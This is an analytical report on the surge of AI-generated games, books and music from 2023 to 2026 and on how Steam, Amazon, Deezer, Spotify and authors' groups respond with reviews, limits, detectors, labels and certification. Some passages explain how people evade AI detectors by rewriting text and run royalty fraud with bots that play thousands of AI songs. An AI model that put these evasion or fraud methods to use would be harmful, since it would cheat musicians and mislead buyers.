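### Twelve days for a review

Valve reviews each store page and each build of a game before release. According to Valve's *Review Process*, reviewers install the build on a freshly wiped machine, start it as a customer would, and compare it with the store page as they play. The listed features and languages must work, and the screenshots and description must match the game. A game need not be perfect, but it must not crash at launch or often during play. These checks don't cover whether the game is enjoyable or resembles another one, so a generated clone that runs and has an accurate page meets the published standard.

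Even this limited review fell behind in 2026. Valve aims to review a build within three to five business days, but by the end of November it was taking up to 12, Popa reported. Some developers missed their planned launch dates. As in the earlier queue example, delays grow quickly as a review team nears its capacity. Much of the delay came from builds that failed and needed a second review. Valve said it sometimes received builds that nobody had ever played via Steam.

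In early November 2026, Valve began requiring developers to run their game through Steam for at least five minutes before submitting it (Dent, *Valve just changed its Steam release rules*, 4 November 2026). The playtime can come from any user, but it must be recent. The rule should catch missing files and wrong settings, which are common mistakes. It does little to prevent mass production, since someone with 100 generated games could comply in a little over eight hours by leaving each one running unattended.

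Fewer failed reviews would reduce the workload, but not by enough to offset the growth in releases. Suppose that a third of builds fail each review and developers resubmit until they pass. 100 games would then take 150 reviews on average, and the roughly 2,000 releases of October 2025 would have needed about 3,000. If the new rule cut the failure rate to a tenth of builds, 100 games would take 111 reviews, but this October's 3,765 releases would still have needed about 4,200. Demos add to the workload, and developers pay no extra fee for them.

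Reviewers can also help developers fix their games. The team behind a small multiplayer game said Steam's staff had helped fix its broken build before a Next Fest instead of rejecting it, according to Notebookcheck's *Indie dev says Steam helped fix their broken game before Next Fest*. Such help matters most to beginners, but reviewers with a long queue have less time for it.

### The cancelled festival

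On 30 November 2026 Valve cancelled the Next Fest planned for 22 February to 1 March 2027. It gave three reasons, according to Output Lag. A large increase in games, demos and add-ons had delayed reviews, and developers rushing to get demos approved before each festival made the delays worse. The festival had also grown so large that Valve had to rethink how to present the games. Lastly, many new developers were signing up through Steam Direct and waiting longer than usual for Valve to admit them.

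Valve apologised for the disruption, said it was hiring more reviewers, and promised tools to help developers find faults before submitting. It did not mention AI. It aims to hold the next festival in June, with personal recommendations from the first day and what it called "a measured amount of randomness" to give new games a chance.

The size of the increase in Steam Next Fest demos depends on the count used. How to Market a Game counted 4,382 entries in June 2026 and 7,240 in October, a rise of 65%. Engadget's *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos* gives 8,700 titles, apparently for the June festival, based on games site Eurogamer's search of SteamDB. That is almost twice How to Market a Game's June count, so SteamDB's list may have included each game and its demo as separate titles.

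If so, the festival's AI share is uncertain too. Eurogamer found AI disclosures on 1,704 titles, or 19.5% of 8,700. If each disclosure appeared on only one of a game's two listings, the true share was about 39%, close to the rate for all releases that year. The games site TechRaptor counted 504 demos that disclosed AI at the October 2025 festival (cited in Kleszyk, *Steam Next Fest severely disappointed players. More than 500 games used AI*). That was about 17% of the demos, according to *Valve承認Steam AI垃圾遊戲氾濫但解方還在想 暫不限制開發者上架* (薯泥, 2026).

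For many developers, the cancellation removed their best chance of free publicity. Inquisitr's *Valve cancels February’s Steam Next Fest after entries climb to 7,240 games* (2026) collects reactions, mostly from interviews by The Verge. Heather Flowers, who made *Unfair Flips*, said a decent game that entered the festival with 1,000 wishlists used to leave with about 1,500. Matt Sharp, a solo developer who started work on a game after losing his job in May, called the cancellation a terrible decision, especially so close to the date. He is keeping his early 2027 release date.

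Valve admits only unreleased games to the festival. A studio that has planned a release for April must therefore either delay it until the June festival or give up its place, as GeekRadar's *Valve cancels February’s Steam Next Fest. Spring releases lose their demo window* (2026) points out. If a small studio delays, it has to pay its staff for two more months without income from the game. Other organisers, including the games site Itch.io, have planned events for late February to fill the gap.

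Players had less to lose than developers from the cancellation of Steam Next Fest. In Japan, *「うちのチームは大惨事」Steam Nextフェス中止にインディー開発者から悲鳴* (焦生肉, 2026) reported alarm among developers, but also comments from players who would welcome the cancellation if it reduced the number of shoddy games.

Hunt (2026), in *I don't blame Valve for cancelling February's Next Fest*, was among the critics who accepted the decision but objected to the explanation, arguing that Valve was pretending AI was not the reason. The release figures support the view that AI was the cause. Valve's explanation is also accurate, since the work of reviewing a game depends little on who or what made it.

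The more serious criticism concerns the remedies. In *Valve Unwilling To Mention Enormous AI-Generated Elephant In Room*, Plunkett (2026) argued that changing recommendations would not reduce the number of games submitted, and asked what Valve would do when there were 28,000. He is right that ranking cannot shorten the queue, because every game has to pass review before Steam can rank it. More reviewers and fewer failed builds will shorten it, but only until submissions grow again. None of the measures Valve announced raises the $100 fee or, as Nintendo did, limits how many games a developer may submit. Either change would reduce submissions whether or not developers admitted to using AI. A limit would harm beginners less than a higher fee, but Valve would have to stop people from signing up again under other names, and it already has a backlog of new developers waiting for approval.

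## Books and music, 2023 to 2026

Short-story magazines faced Valve's queue problem more than three years earlier. Clarkesworld, an American science-fiction magazine, pays about 12 cents a word and lets anyone submit a story for free. By 20 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the magazine had received about 700 stories from human writers that month and 500 that its editor, Neil Clarke, attributed to chatbots. He closed submissions that day.

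At 12 cents a word, a 4,000-word story earns $480, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of acceptance is worth 48 cents. That may tempt someone who can generate a story in a few minutes, though not someone who would spend weeks writing one. Clarke blamed online advice about making easy money. He thought the generated stories were bad and was confident that he could recognise them, so readers were in no danger of buying them, but they wasted the time of the people who had to open each file.

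Clarke disliked all the obvious remedies. A submission fee would shut out writers in poor countries, and accepting work only from established authors would shut out new ones. He considered detection software too unreliable and identity checks too expensive for a magazine. He reopened submissions in March with new filtering and kept the details private so that spammers could not work around it.

Amazon, which sells about two thirds of the world's ebooks, does not judge the merit of books self-published through its Kindle service. In September 2023 it limited each account to three new titles a day. Amazon said then that it had not seen a spike in new titles, but one followed. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted about 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month on Amazon in early 2022 and more than 300,000 in late 2025.

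The cap could hardly have prevented this. It allows an account 1,095 titles a year, whereas Nintendo allowed most publishers five a year. A romance author known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 per novel. That output is less than a fifth of one account's limit. About 3,300 accounts publishing at the limit could supply all 300,000 books a month. The cap does stop someone from uploading thousands of files by script. A limit of one book a month would affect few novelists, but it would hurt writers of short serials, and Amazon would have to catch people who opened extra accounts.

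### Half the sales, many more titles

A flood of books hurts other writers only if it takes sales or attention from them. Chakrabarty, Liu and two colleagues tested for this effect using 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They left out books that had never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million sellers and sampled the rest at random within each genre. They got the full texts by asking authors, borrowing from libraries or buying copies, and a large publisher supplied daily sales through June 2026.

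Pangram, a commercial AI detector, divided each book into passages and labelled each passage. The researchers counted the passages it did not label as human-written and sorted the books into three groups. The table covers sales from pre-orders to the 90th day after release.

| Share of the text flagged by the detector | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
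| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% (substantially AI) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The average substantially AI book sold about half as many copies as the average book with no AI text. But some sold very well, and the most successful, a novel, earned $643,000 from 80,431 copies at about $8 each, which makes it hard to call junk. By the second quarter of 2026, substantially AI books accounted for about a fifth of all copies sold in the sample, up from almost none in early 2023.

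The top-earning books with AI text also repeated rare phrases from existing books more often. In the top 200, 41.6% of the words belonged to phrases that appear in at most five other books and nowhere in a very large sample of the web. The figure was 37.2% for top-earning self-published books with no AI text and 19.1% for novels that had won or been nominated for literary awards. Most of the difference is therefore between genre and literary fiction, and the measure cannot show that a book copied any particular work.

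Quarterly revenue was 8.9 times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, but the number of titles that sold at least one copy was 19.2 times as high, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half. Much of that fall could come from the way the sample was built rather than from dilution. The sample contains no book released before 2023, so the first quarter has only new books and later quarters have a growing number of old ones, which usually sell less. If the same number of novels came out every quarter, and each earned $10 in its first quarter and $2 in every later one, average revenue per title would drop from $10 to about $2.60 by the thirteenth quarter with no dilution.

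The researchers' other comparison avoids this problem by counting only each book's launch revenue, up to the 90th day. Among books that sold at least one copy, average launch revenue rose in 2024 and then fell below its 2023 level in 2025. It fell in six of eight genres for all books, and in seven of eight for books with no AI text. The drop among books with no AI text matters more, because weak new books can lower the overall average without taking sales from other books.

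These comparisons cannot prove that AI caused the fall, since nobody could observe the same market without AI. Readers' tastes may have changed, and human writers may have published more. In fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the genre that AI reached latest and least, launch revenue for books with no AI text rose by 35%. The researchers take this as a sign that a general slump was not responsible for the fall. But a fashion for fantasy would produce the same result, and eight genres is a small sample.

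The groups also depend on what the detector can identify. A novel whose plot came from a chatbot but whose sentences are the author's own counts as human, while a human draft that AI has polished may not. A single flagged passage moves a book out of the top row of the table. Pangram's published false-alarm rate is 0.04%, and if that applied to each passage, a wholly human novel of 200 passages would have an 8% chance of at least one flag. The 25% cutoff is safer, because the substantially AI books still had a smaller share of sales than of titles when the researchers moved it anywhere between 10% and 50%.

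Evidence on cause and effect is stronger for images. Goldberg and Lam (2025) compared changes in affected and unaffected groups on an online marketplace for stock images. They found that AI images crowded out the production of other images, although the quality and variety of what people bought went up. Novels may be harder to displace, because a reader often wants the next book by a particular author, while someone who needs a picture of a handshake can use any good one.

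### What the extra books are worth to readers

Readers can gain from a flood of new books that costs authors money. Reimers and Waldfogel tried to measure that gain across all kinds of ebooks. They ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books and found AI text in 30% of those released in 2023 and more than 60% by late 2025. These shares are much higher than in the study of novels because they included books that hardly sell and nonfiction such as travel guides, where releases grew ninefold and AI was most common.

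They then estimated readers' consumer surplus with and without the AI books. They had no sales figures, so they used the number of ratings each book had received. In their main estimate, the AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. The 2025 figure could be from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how easily readers swap one book for another.

That gain is small given that releases tripled. The additional titles did not improve the top 200 books in each category and month. The gain came from books further down the list that a modest number of people read. Waldfogel argued for open entry in music on the grounds that nobody can predict the hits. AI books, however, were somewhat predictably weaker, because inexperienced and less successful authors were the most likely to use AI. When the researchers compared books by the same author, the gap between those with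 and without AI was only 35 to 40% as large.

The estimate rests on two assumptions. The first, built into this kind of demand model, is that an extra book can never make readers worse off, so the estimate could not have been negative. The model leaves out the time people spend looking through bad books and any good books they miss as a result. The second assumption, which the evidence supports better, is that the same human-written books would have appeared without AI. Authors who were already publishing before 2023 released more books from 2024 onwards, and only about a tenth of their new books contained AI.

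The two studies can both be right, because each book may earn less while readers as a whole have slightly more to enjoy. In Akerlof's account, the serious damage comes when good sellers leave the market, and Reimers and Waldfogel saw no sign of that by the end of 2025. But writers may take longer than two years to respond to falling income, especially those with another job.

### How fake listeners take real money

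Dilution was worse for human writers in genres with more books in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library, which pays all its authors from one fund. In those genres, books with no AI text led substantially AI books in sales share by 8.5 percentage points less than in other genres. Music streaming services similarly put part of their income into a royalty pool and divide it according to the number of plays. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out that the pool is finite, so money paid to fraudsters leaves less for everyone else.

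If a royalty pool of $1 million is divided among 100 million plays, each play earns one cent. If 2 million of those plays are fake, the fraudster collects $20,000. A musician with a million real plays receives $10,000 instead of the $10,204 she would have received without the fraud. Her loss is too small to notice, and listeners lose nothing directly. Because the fraudster does not have to deceive customers, ratings, refunds and free samples do not help against this fraud.

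AI makes streaming fraud harder to detect because fraudsters can spread fake plays over many songs. According to The Next Web (2026), they generate thousands of songs, upload them in bulk and pay for bots to play them, and one American pleaded guilty to an $8 million version of this scheme. His indictment includes a plan he wrote in 2017 for 1,040 fake accounts that would each play 636 songs a day. He estimated that this would earn about $1.2 million a year at half a cent a play. Those 661,440 daily plays would have attracted attention at once on a single song by an unknown artist. Spread over 10,000 songs, they come to about 66 each, but nobody could record that many songs by hand.

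Each account in that plan would have earned about $95 a month, many times the price of a subscription. Such a profit is possible when a service pools subscription payments, because heavy users then direct money that other people paid. Since 2021, SoundCloud, another streaming service, has divided some subscribers' payments only among the independent musicians they play. Under that system, a bot account that pays $10 a month cannot earn more than $10, however many songs it plays. Stolen accounts would still be profitable, and the system moves money away from honest musicians whose fans listen all day.

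Since 2024, Spotify has instead paid recording royalties only on songs with at least 1,000 plays in the previous year. The rule costs each honest newcomer little, about $4 for a song with 800 real plays. But it does not stop fraud on a large scale. At 661,440 plays a day, the American's accounts could have taken 10,000 songs past the threshold in 15 days.

### Deezer's counts

The French streaming service Deezer has the best public figures because it has run its own AI detector on new uploads since January 2025. The April 2025 figure is Deezer's estimate, as repeated by WIPO. Later counts come from Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), a January announcement by Deezer (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (Deezer, 2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

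| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 20,000 | 18% | About 91,000 |
| September 2025 | Over 30,000 | 28% | About 77,000 |
| January 2026 | Over 60,000 | 39% | About 94,000 |
| June 2026 | About 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | Under 90,000 on those days |

As on Steam, AI products have mostly added to the others rather than replaced them. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, again gave Deezer's figure as nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day in October. Either growth had paused or Deezer had not updated the number.

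Fully AI-generated music makes up 1 to 3% of plays on Deezer, up from about 0.5% in September 2025. Deezer found that up to 85% of the plays of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If AI tracks get 2% of plays and 85% of those are fake, real people playing AI tracks account for 0.3% of all plays, and the fake plays account for 1.7%, roughly a fifth of the fraud on the service. The figures come from two different years, so AI tracks' true share of the fraud could easily be half that or less, but most streaming fraud evidently uses tracks that Deezer has not identified as AI.

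The share of listening is low partly because Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations. Other services' customers seem to have encountered more of them. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. A single track was enough to count, even in a library of hundreds, but 74% of streaming users in the accompanying survey thought they had none.

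### Hiding, deleting and banning

Deezer labels albums that its detector flags for AI-generated music and excludes the tracks from automatic recommendations and editorial playlists. By August 2026 it had done this to more than 42 million tracks. Before the end of the year, users are due to get a setting that also removes AI music from their search results. An optional filter makes sense because listeners are divided. In the same survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, while 61% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

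Leaving a track out of recommendations protects listeners but does little against fraud, because a bot plays whatever its owner tells it to. Deezer fights fraud by detecting fake plays and excluding them from the royalty pool. In July 2026 it said it would also delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months. The six-month rule removes abandoned files, but uploaders can get around it by having a bot play each track twice a year.

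Spotify began by targeting uploaders' conduct, with a spam filter announced in September 2025. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*, the filter looks for mass uploads, duplicates with altered details, tricks to rise in search results, and tracks that last just over 30 seconds, the point at which a play starts to earn money. None of these criteria depends on whether AI made the music, so the filter can catch junk that people made by hand, and it leaves alone a musician who releases one AI-assisted song a month. In October 2026, McNeal (2026) reported in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* that the company had taken more than 50 million slop and spam tracks out of recommendations over the past year. The total for outright removals was still over 75 million, the same figure Spotify gave in September 2025, so it does not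 show how many tracks Spotify has deleted since.

In 2026 Spotify also moved partway towards Deezer's approach. It gives artists who exist only as AI creations an "AI Persona" badge and plans to keep their music out of recommended playlists, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026). Listeners might want such a label because an invented band can become popular, as The Velvet Sundown did in 2025. Spotify told Fortune (2026) that musicians use AI in many ways, but that it could help make "a clear determination" about whether a profile represents a real person. That is easier to judge than how much of a song a machine wrote, though a fraudster can hire someone to be the face of an account.

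Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from musicians, went furthest. In January 2026 it banned music made wholly or in substantial part with AI, asked users to report it, and reserved the right to remove tracks on suspicion alone. Bandcamp has no royalty pool for bots to drain, since buyers' money goes to the musicians whose records they choose, so the ban mainly serves customers who want to support human musicians. It also removes AI music that some buyers would have liked, and sellers willing to lie can evade it most easily.

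### Musicians removed by mistake

Independent musicians have complained for several years that streaming services or distributors (the companies that pass their music to the services) removed songs because of fake plays the musicians had not ordered. This commonly happens because fraudsters have their bots play genuine songs alongside the fraudsters' own to look like ordinary listeners, or because musicians pay for promotion without realising that the promoter uses bots. WIPO notes that companies selling bot plays present them as a legitimate way to build an audience.

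A musician accused of fake plays has little evidence to defend herself with, because the service holds the data on who played the song. Since 2024 Spotify has also charged distributors a penalty for tracks with mostly fake plays. A distributor that earns a few cents from a small artist has little reason to investigate, and saves money by deleting her song at the first warning. The evidence is mostly individual accounts, so the number of honest musicians affected is unknown.

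Deezer says its AI detector wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. About 90,000 human-made tracks arrive each day, so the detector could wrongly flag up to nine a day, or about 3,300 a year. Deezer stops recommending the tracks it flags, while a wrong decision at Bandcamp loses the musician the sale. Deezer's errors are especially serious for unknown musicians under its new rule, which will delete tracks that go unplayed for six months, because a song Deezer doesn't recommend is less likely to find a listener.

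## AI labels, detectors and human-made marks, 2023 to 2026

Deezer labels albums that its software flags as AI-generated. Amazon shows Kindle buyers no such label, although it has asked authors about their use of AI since September 2023. Some readers want this information because they prefer human writers or want to support them. As with games and music, however, whether AI was used is a poor guide to quality.

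### What sellers declare

Amazon's *Content Guidelines* require anyone who publishes through its Kindle service to report AI-generated text, images or translations. Text counts as AI-generated if an AI tool produced it, even if the author then edited it heavily. If an author writes a draft and uses AI to refine it, the work is "AI-assisted" and the author need not report it.

Amazon does not show these declarations to customers. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, tried to persuade it to, but wrote in a letter printed in Friedman's *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification* that the company "still refuses to make the info public". The small book site MyBibliotheca began showing AI disclosures to readers in November 2026. Its *Disclosing AI on ARC and The Commons* (2026) requires authors to say whether they used AI and what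 for. Readers see an "AI disclosed" badge on the cover and a note on the book's page that nobody has checked the disclosure.

Authors may well be more honest in private declarations, because they lose no sales when they disclose AI use only to Amazon. But these declarations do not help readers, and outsiders cannot tell what Amazon does with them.

A public AI label gives sellers a reason to lie, and the reason gets stronger the more buyers care whether a work is AI-made. Suppose an AI-written book would earn $10,000 without a label, and exposure would cost its author half of that. If a label would cut sales by 6%, leaving it off saves the author $600, which is profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 12%. If a label would cut sales by 30%, leaving it off saves $3,000 and is profitable on average if the chance is below 60%.

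Developers of good games may have the most reason to hide their use of AI. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds AI stigma on Steam* reports an analysis that adjusted for publisher, game type and the developer's experience. Games that disclosed AI got about 53% fewer customer reviews, a rough proxy for sales. The gap was larger for more accomplished developers, and the analysts saw no difference among low-quality games. The AI games may also have been worse in ways the analysts did not measure. But if disclosure itself caused the gap, developers of good games have reason to keep quiet, while developers of low-quality games can disclose without losing sales. Buyers would then find more low-quality games behind the label and avoid it even more.

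In theory, sellers should gain nothing by staying silent, because disclosure should spread from the best sellers downward, as certification does in Viscusi's account. But the food research that Erlei and colleagues summarise found that makers of better products volunteered nutrition labels and the others often did not, while compulsory labels shifted demand. Governments can enforce nutrition labels because laboratories can measure the sugar in a biscuit. Nobody can test a novel for AI use with the same confidence, so a compulsory AI label mostly binds honest authors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that even newspapers, which have reputations to protect, tend not to disclose their use of AI.

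### How buyers react to a label

Most experiments show people the same work under different labels, so any difference in their ratings comes from the label. Justin Berg of the University of Michigan and two colleagues ran 16 such experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, using writing by ChatGPT. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, people rated the writing 6.2% lower on average when they knew AI was involved. Presenting the work as a collaboration with a human did not reliably reduce the difference.

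People who rate AI writing lower may still pay for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with 654 Americans and a story that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the participants believed Brown had written it, and the other half were told that ChatGPT had. The researchers stopped the story midway and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each participant would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the end. Participants who knew that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, but they offered almost exactly as much money and work as the others and spent about as long reading. This was true even of the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing.

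Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, a study of 2,870 British adults. Demand for a news outlet's newsletter hardly changed when an article had an AI image, labelled or not, and participants were poor at remembering where the image came from.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that author labels had no reliable effect even on ratings. Its 254 participants read a 200-word story with a human label, an AI label or no author line. An experiment with about 85 people per version would miss an effect as large as Abel and Johnson's about half the time, so this result does not contradict the larger studies.

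Labels probably matter more before people start reading. Abel and Johnson's participants were already halfway through the story, and the researchers caution that their result may not apply to the decision to start, which is the one a customer makes on a store page. In a field test, disclosing that an ad was AI-generated cut clicks by about 31.5%, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*.

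In some settings an AI label makes people trust information more. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, ran a nine-month experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales site. Most users saw a summary of customers' reviews beside each car, labelled "AI-Generated" for some of them. Where the summary listed both strengths and weaknesses, the group that saw the label requested 2,164 dealer appointments and bought 38 cars, while a group of about the same size without the label requested 1,752 appointments and bought 70 cars. The researchers think shoppers assumed that AI had gone through all the reviews, and so took both the praise and the complaints more seriously. The purchase numbers are small. The label also described the summary rather than the car, so the experiment offers little evidence about products made by AI.

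Labelling some items also changes how people see the rest. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of which had AI images. Some participants saw no labels, and others saw labels on three of the six. With labels, belief that the pictured events had happened fell by about 0.27 standard deviations for the labelled images and rose by about a fifth as much for the unlabelled ones. If only honest sellers label their AI products, buyers may be more likely to think the unlabelled ones were made by people.

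### When readers guess

When a work has no label, people guess whether AI made it, and their guesses depend on whether they like it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit the art they love to humans, even when AI made it. Readers may therefore mistake a good AI book for human work and suspect that AI wrote a bad book by a human.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 reviews of one to three stars, covering 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and its scores almost always agreed with Dibia's own scores for 50 of the reviews. Only 38 reviews (4.4%) raised the suspicion. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, but that is 13 of 37 reviews, all of them about three titles. It was below 6% in every other category.

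Few reviewers gave evidence that could establish whether AI had written the book. Two of the 38 did not mention AI authorship. Of the other 36, seven gave no reason, and 19 pointed mainly to style, shallow content or poor writing. Only seven relied on something concrete, such as flawed AI images or an author who did not seem to exist. Two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

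Complaints that a book is AI-generated are more convincing when several reviewers independently cite concrete evidence, but Dibia found this for only four books. One reviewer of a herb guide complained that AI had generated it, that its author did not exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants. The wrong photographs could harm a reader, but a careless human could have made the same mistake.

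Suspicion of AI did not visibly hurt sales. Reviewers suspected AI in half of the 18 critical reviews collected for the most-accused book, yet it had 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews. Accused books also ranked about as high on their bestseller lists as the others. But the study covered only bestsellers, so it could not include any book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

### How often detectors are wrong

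A store could use software to identify AI-written books instead of relying on readers' guesses. As with rejections in app review, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how common AI-written books are. Suppose a store runs a detector on 10,000 books, and the detector catches 95% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones.

| Share of books that are AI-written | AI books flagged | Human books flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
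|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 | 80 | 4% |
| 2% | 190 | 98 | 34% |

The best detectors now make far fewer false accusations than this on purely human text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) ran Pangram on 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts and found one wrong flag, a rate of 0.02%, though the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.11%. At 0.02%, the store where 2% of books are AI-written would wrongly flag about two human books, and 1% of its flags would be wrong. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that neither Pangram nor its rival GPTZero wrongly flagged any of 200 human texts, though a sample of that size cannot rule out a rate of 1.5%.

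About 300,000 new ebooks appear on Amazon each month. If 120,000 of them contain no AI text, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 1,200 books a month, and one with a 0.02% rate would wrongly flag about 24.

The share of AI text that detectors miss is harder to measure. In the study of scientific abstracts, Pangram's miss rate depended strongly on which model had rewritten them, so a figure for this year's models may not hold for next year's. Cheats can also rewrite AI text to avoid detection. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested GPTZero on AI-processed versions of abstracts from 2013 to 2015. GPTZero missed 44% of them, and 96% after a further round of rewriting meant to make them read as human. The two detectors also disagree. GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 newspaper articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled as AI.

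The hardest cases are human texts that AI has polished. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after a light AI edit Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the store's rule. Some detectors also return a "mixed" verdict, and the store must decide how to treat it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the false-flag rate on human essays rises sharply when "mixed" counts as AI.

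Testing detectors is also getting harder, because researchers can no longer be sure which recent texts were written by humans. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) used general language models as detectors and found that they wrongly flagged almost none of 9,687 older documents reliably known to be human-written. The models flagged newer articles more often, but some of those may have contained AI writing.

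### Content credentials

Detectors infer a file's origin from its contents, while a content credential is a signed record of that origin that travels with the file. The main format for these credentials comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

1. The camera writes a list of statements, such as the time and the camera model. An image generator would state that AI made the picture.
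2. The camera computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anything in the image changes, and adds it to the list.
3. It signs the list with a private key and attaches a certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms whose key it is.
4. The viewer's software checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts. It then uses the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the list since the signing.
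5. The software computes the hash of the image again. If it matches the one on the list, this is the image that the camera signed.

An editing program that supports the format adds its own signed record and keeps the earlier one, so a viewer can trace the picture's history back to the camera.

A valid credential shows who signed its statements and that nobody has changed them. The statements may still be misleading, since anyone can take a genuine, signed photograph of an AI image on a screen. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a user got one of its cameras to sign an existing image that had no credential. Credentials are even less useful for books, because a novelist could copy out a chatbot's chapter by hand and sign the file.

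A missing credential does not show how a file was made, because most files never had one and the rest can easily lose it. Older cameras and many AI tools do not add credentials. Websites often discard them when compressing uploads, screenshots do not keep them, and forgers can remove them on purpose. Suppose half of 10,000 pictures online are AI-made, AI tools add credentials to 60% of them, and half of these credentials survive uploading. Suppose also that 2% of the human-made pictures have a credential. That leaves 8,400 pictures without one, of which 3,500, or 42%, are AI-made. A missing credential would then lower a viewer's estimate that a picture is AI-made only from 50% to 42%.

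### Marks for human-made work

Authors can also pay for a mark that presents their work as human-made. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* (2023) describes an early one, the Authenticity Initiative, which gave a seal and some publicity to authors who paid $50 a year and pledged not to use AI-generated content.

The best-known American mark is the Authors Guild's "Human Authored", which began in January 2025 for members and opened to other authors in 2026. By March 2026 more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. An outside company checks authors' identities but not their work, although Literary Hub says that authors submit the work for outside verification. The Guild does not vet the text either, because it knows of no truly reliable test, according to its *Human Authored FAQ*.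 The author signs a licence promising that the book contains no more than a minimal amount of AI text, and receives a number that anyone can look up in a public database. Certification is free for members and costs others $10 a title.

An author who lies breaks the contract, infringes the trademark and may be committing consumer fraud. The Guild looks for cheats and asks readers to report them. It can ask retailers to take the book down, or sue the author. Rasenberger thinks few authors will risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars. But she says any lawsuit costs at least six figures and the Guild has no litigation fund. One $100,000 lawsuit would use up the fees from 10,000 titles, so the Guild could probably sue only a few conspicuous cheats.

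The Authors Guild's mark is better at stopping mass production than small-scale use of AI. The Guild limits each author to ten titles a year without special permission, so the romance author who released more than 200 novels in a year would have needed at least 20 verified identities. The contract would be the only check on a novelist who has AI write two books a year.

Friedman, a publishing journalist who has a marketing partnership with the Guild, objects that certification on the honour system is not meaningful. She worries less about scammers than about established authors who are not fully honest. After talking to small presses that use Pangram, she guessed that 25 to 50% of works, particularly nonfiction, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. Rasenberger replied that much of the economy runs on enforceable promises. Publishers also rely on authors' word, as the Guild points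 out, but they invest their own money in a book and read it before publication. The Guild does not expect to break even on the mark, so it has less reason than TRUSTe had to overlook doubtful members.

A rival seal, Verify My Writing, does check the text. It runs manuscripts through Pangram and certifies those that score at least 95 out of 100. A cheat could keep revising an AI-generated manuscript until it passed, and an honest author might fail because an editor had used AI. Friedman knows of no study showing that either kind of mark raises a book's market value.

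The rules also differ on what counts as human-made, for example when a novelist writes a chapter herself and then has AI rewrite the clumsy sentences.

| Who judges | Result |
|---|---|
| Amazon | AI-assisted, so she need not report it |
| MyBibliotheca | She must disclose it, and readers see a badge |
| Authors Guild | The book cannot carry the mark if the rewriting is more than trifling |
| Verify My Writing | Depends on Pangram, which flagged 64% of lightly edited abstracts |

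If Amazon enforced its own rule with a detector, it would accuse many authors who had followed it.

### Labelling laws in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that publish AI output to label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. Companies that make AI systems must mark the output so that software can recognise it. Those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). A voluntary code sets out practical steps, and the European Commission says that companies that do not sign it must show in another way that they comply. Few novels or games count as text on matters of public interest, so their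 sellers will seldom need a visible label. A store could look for the makers' hidden marks, but in text these may not survive heavy editing.

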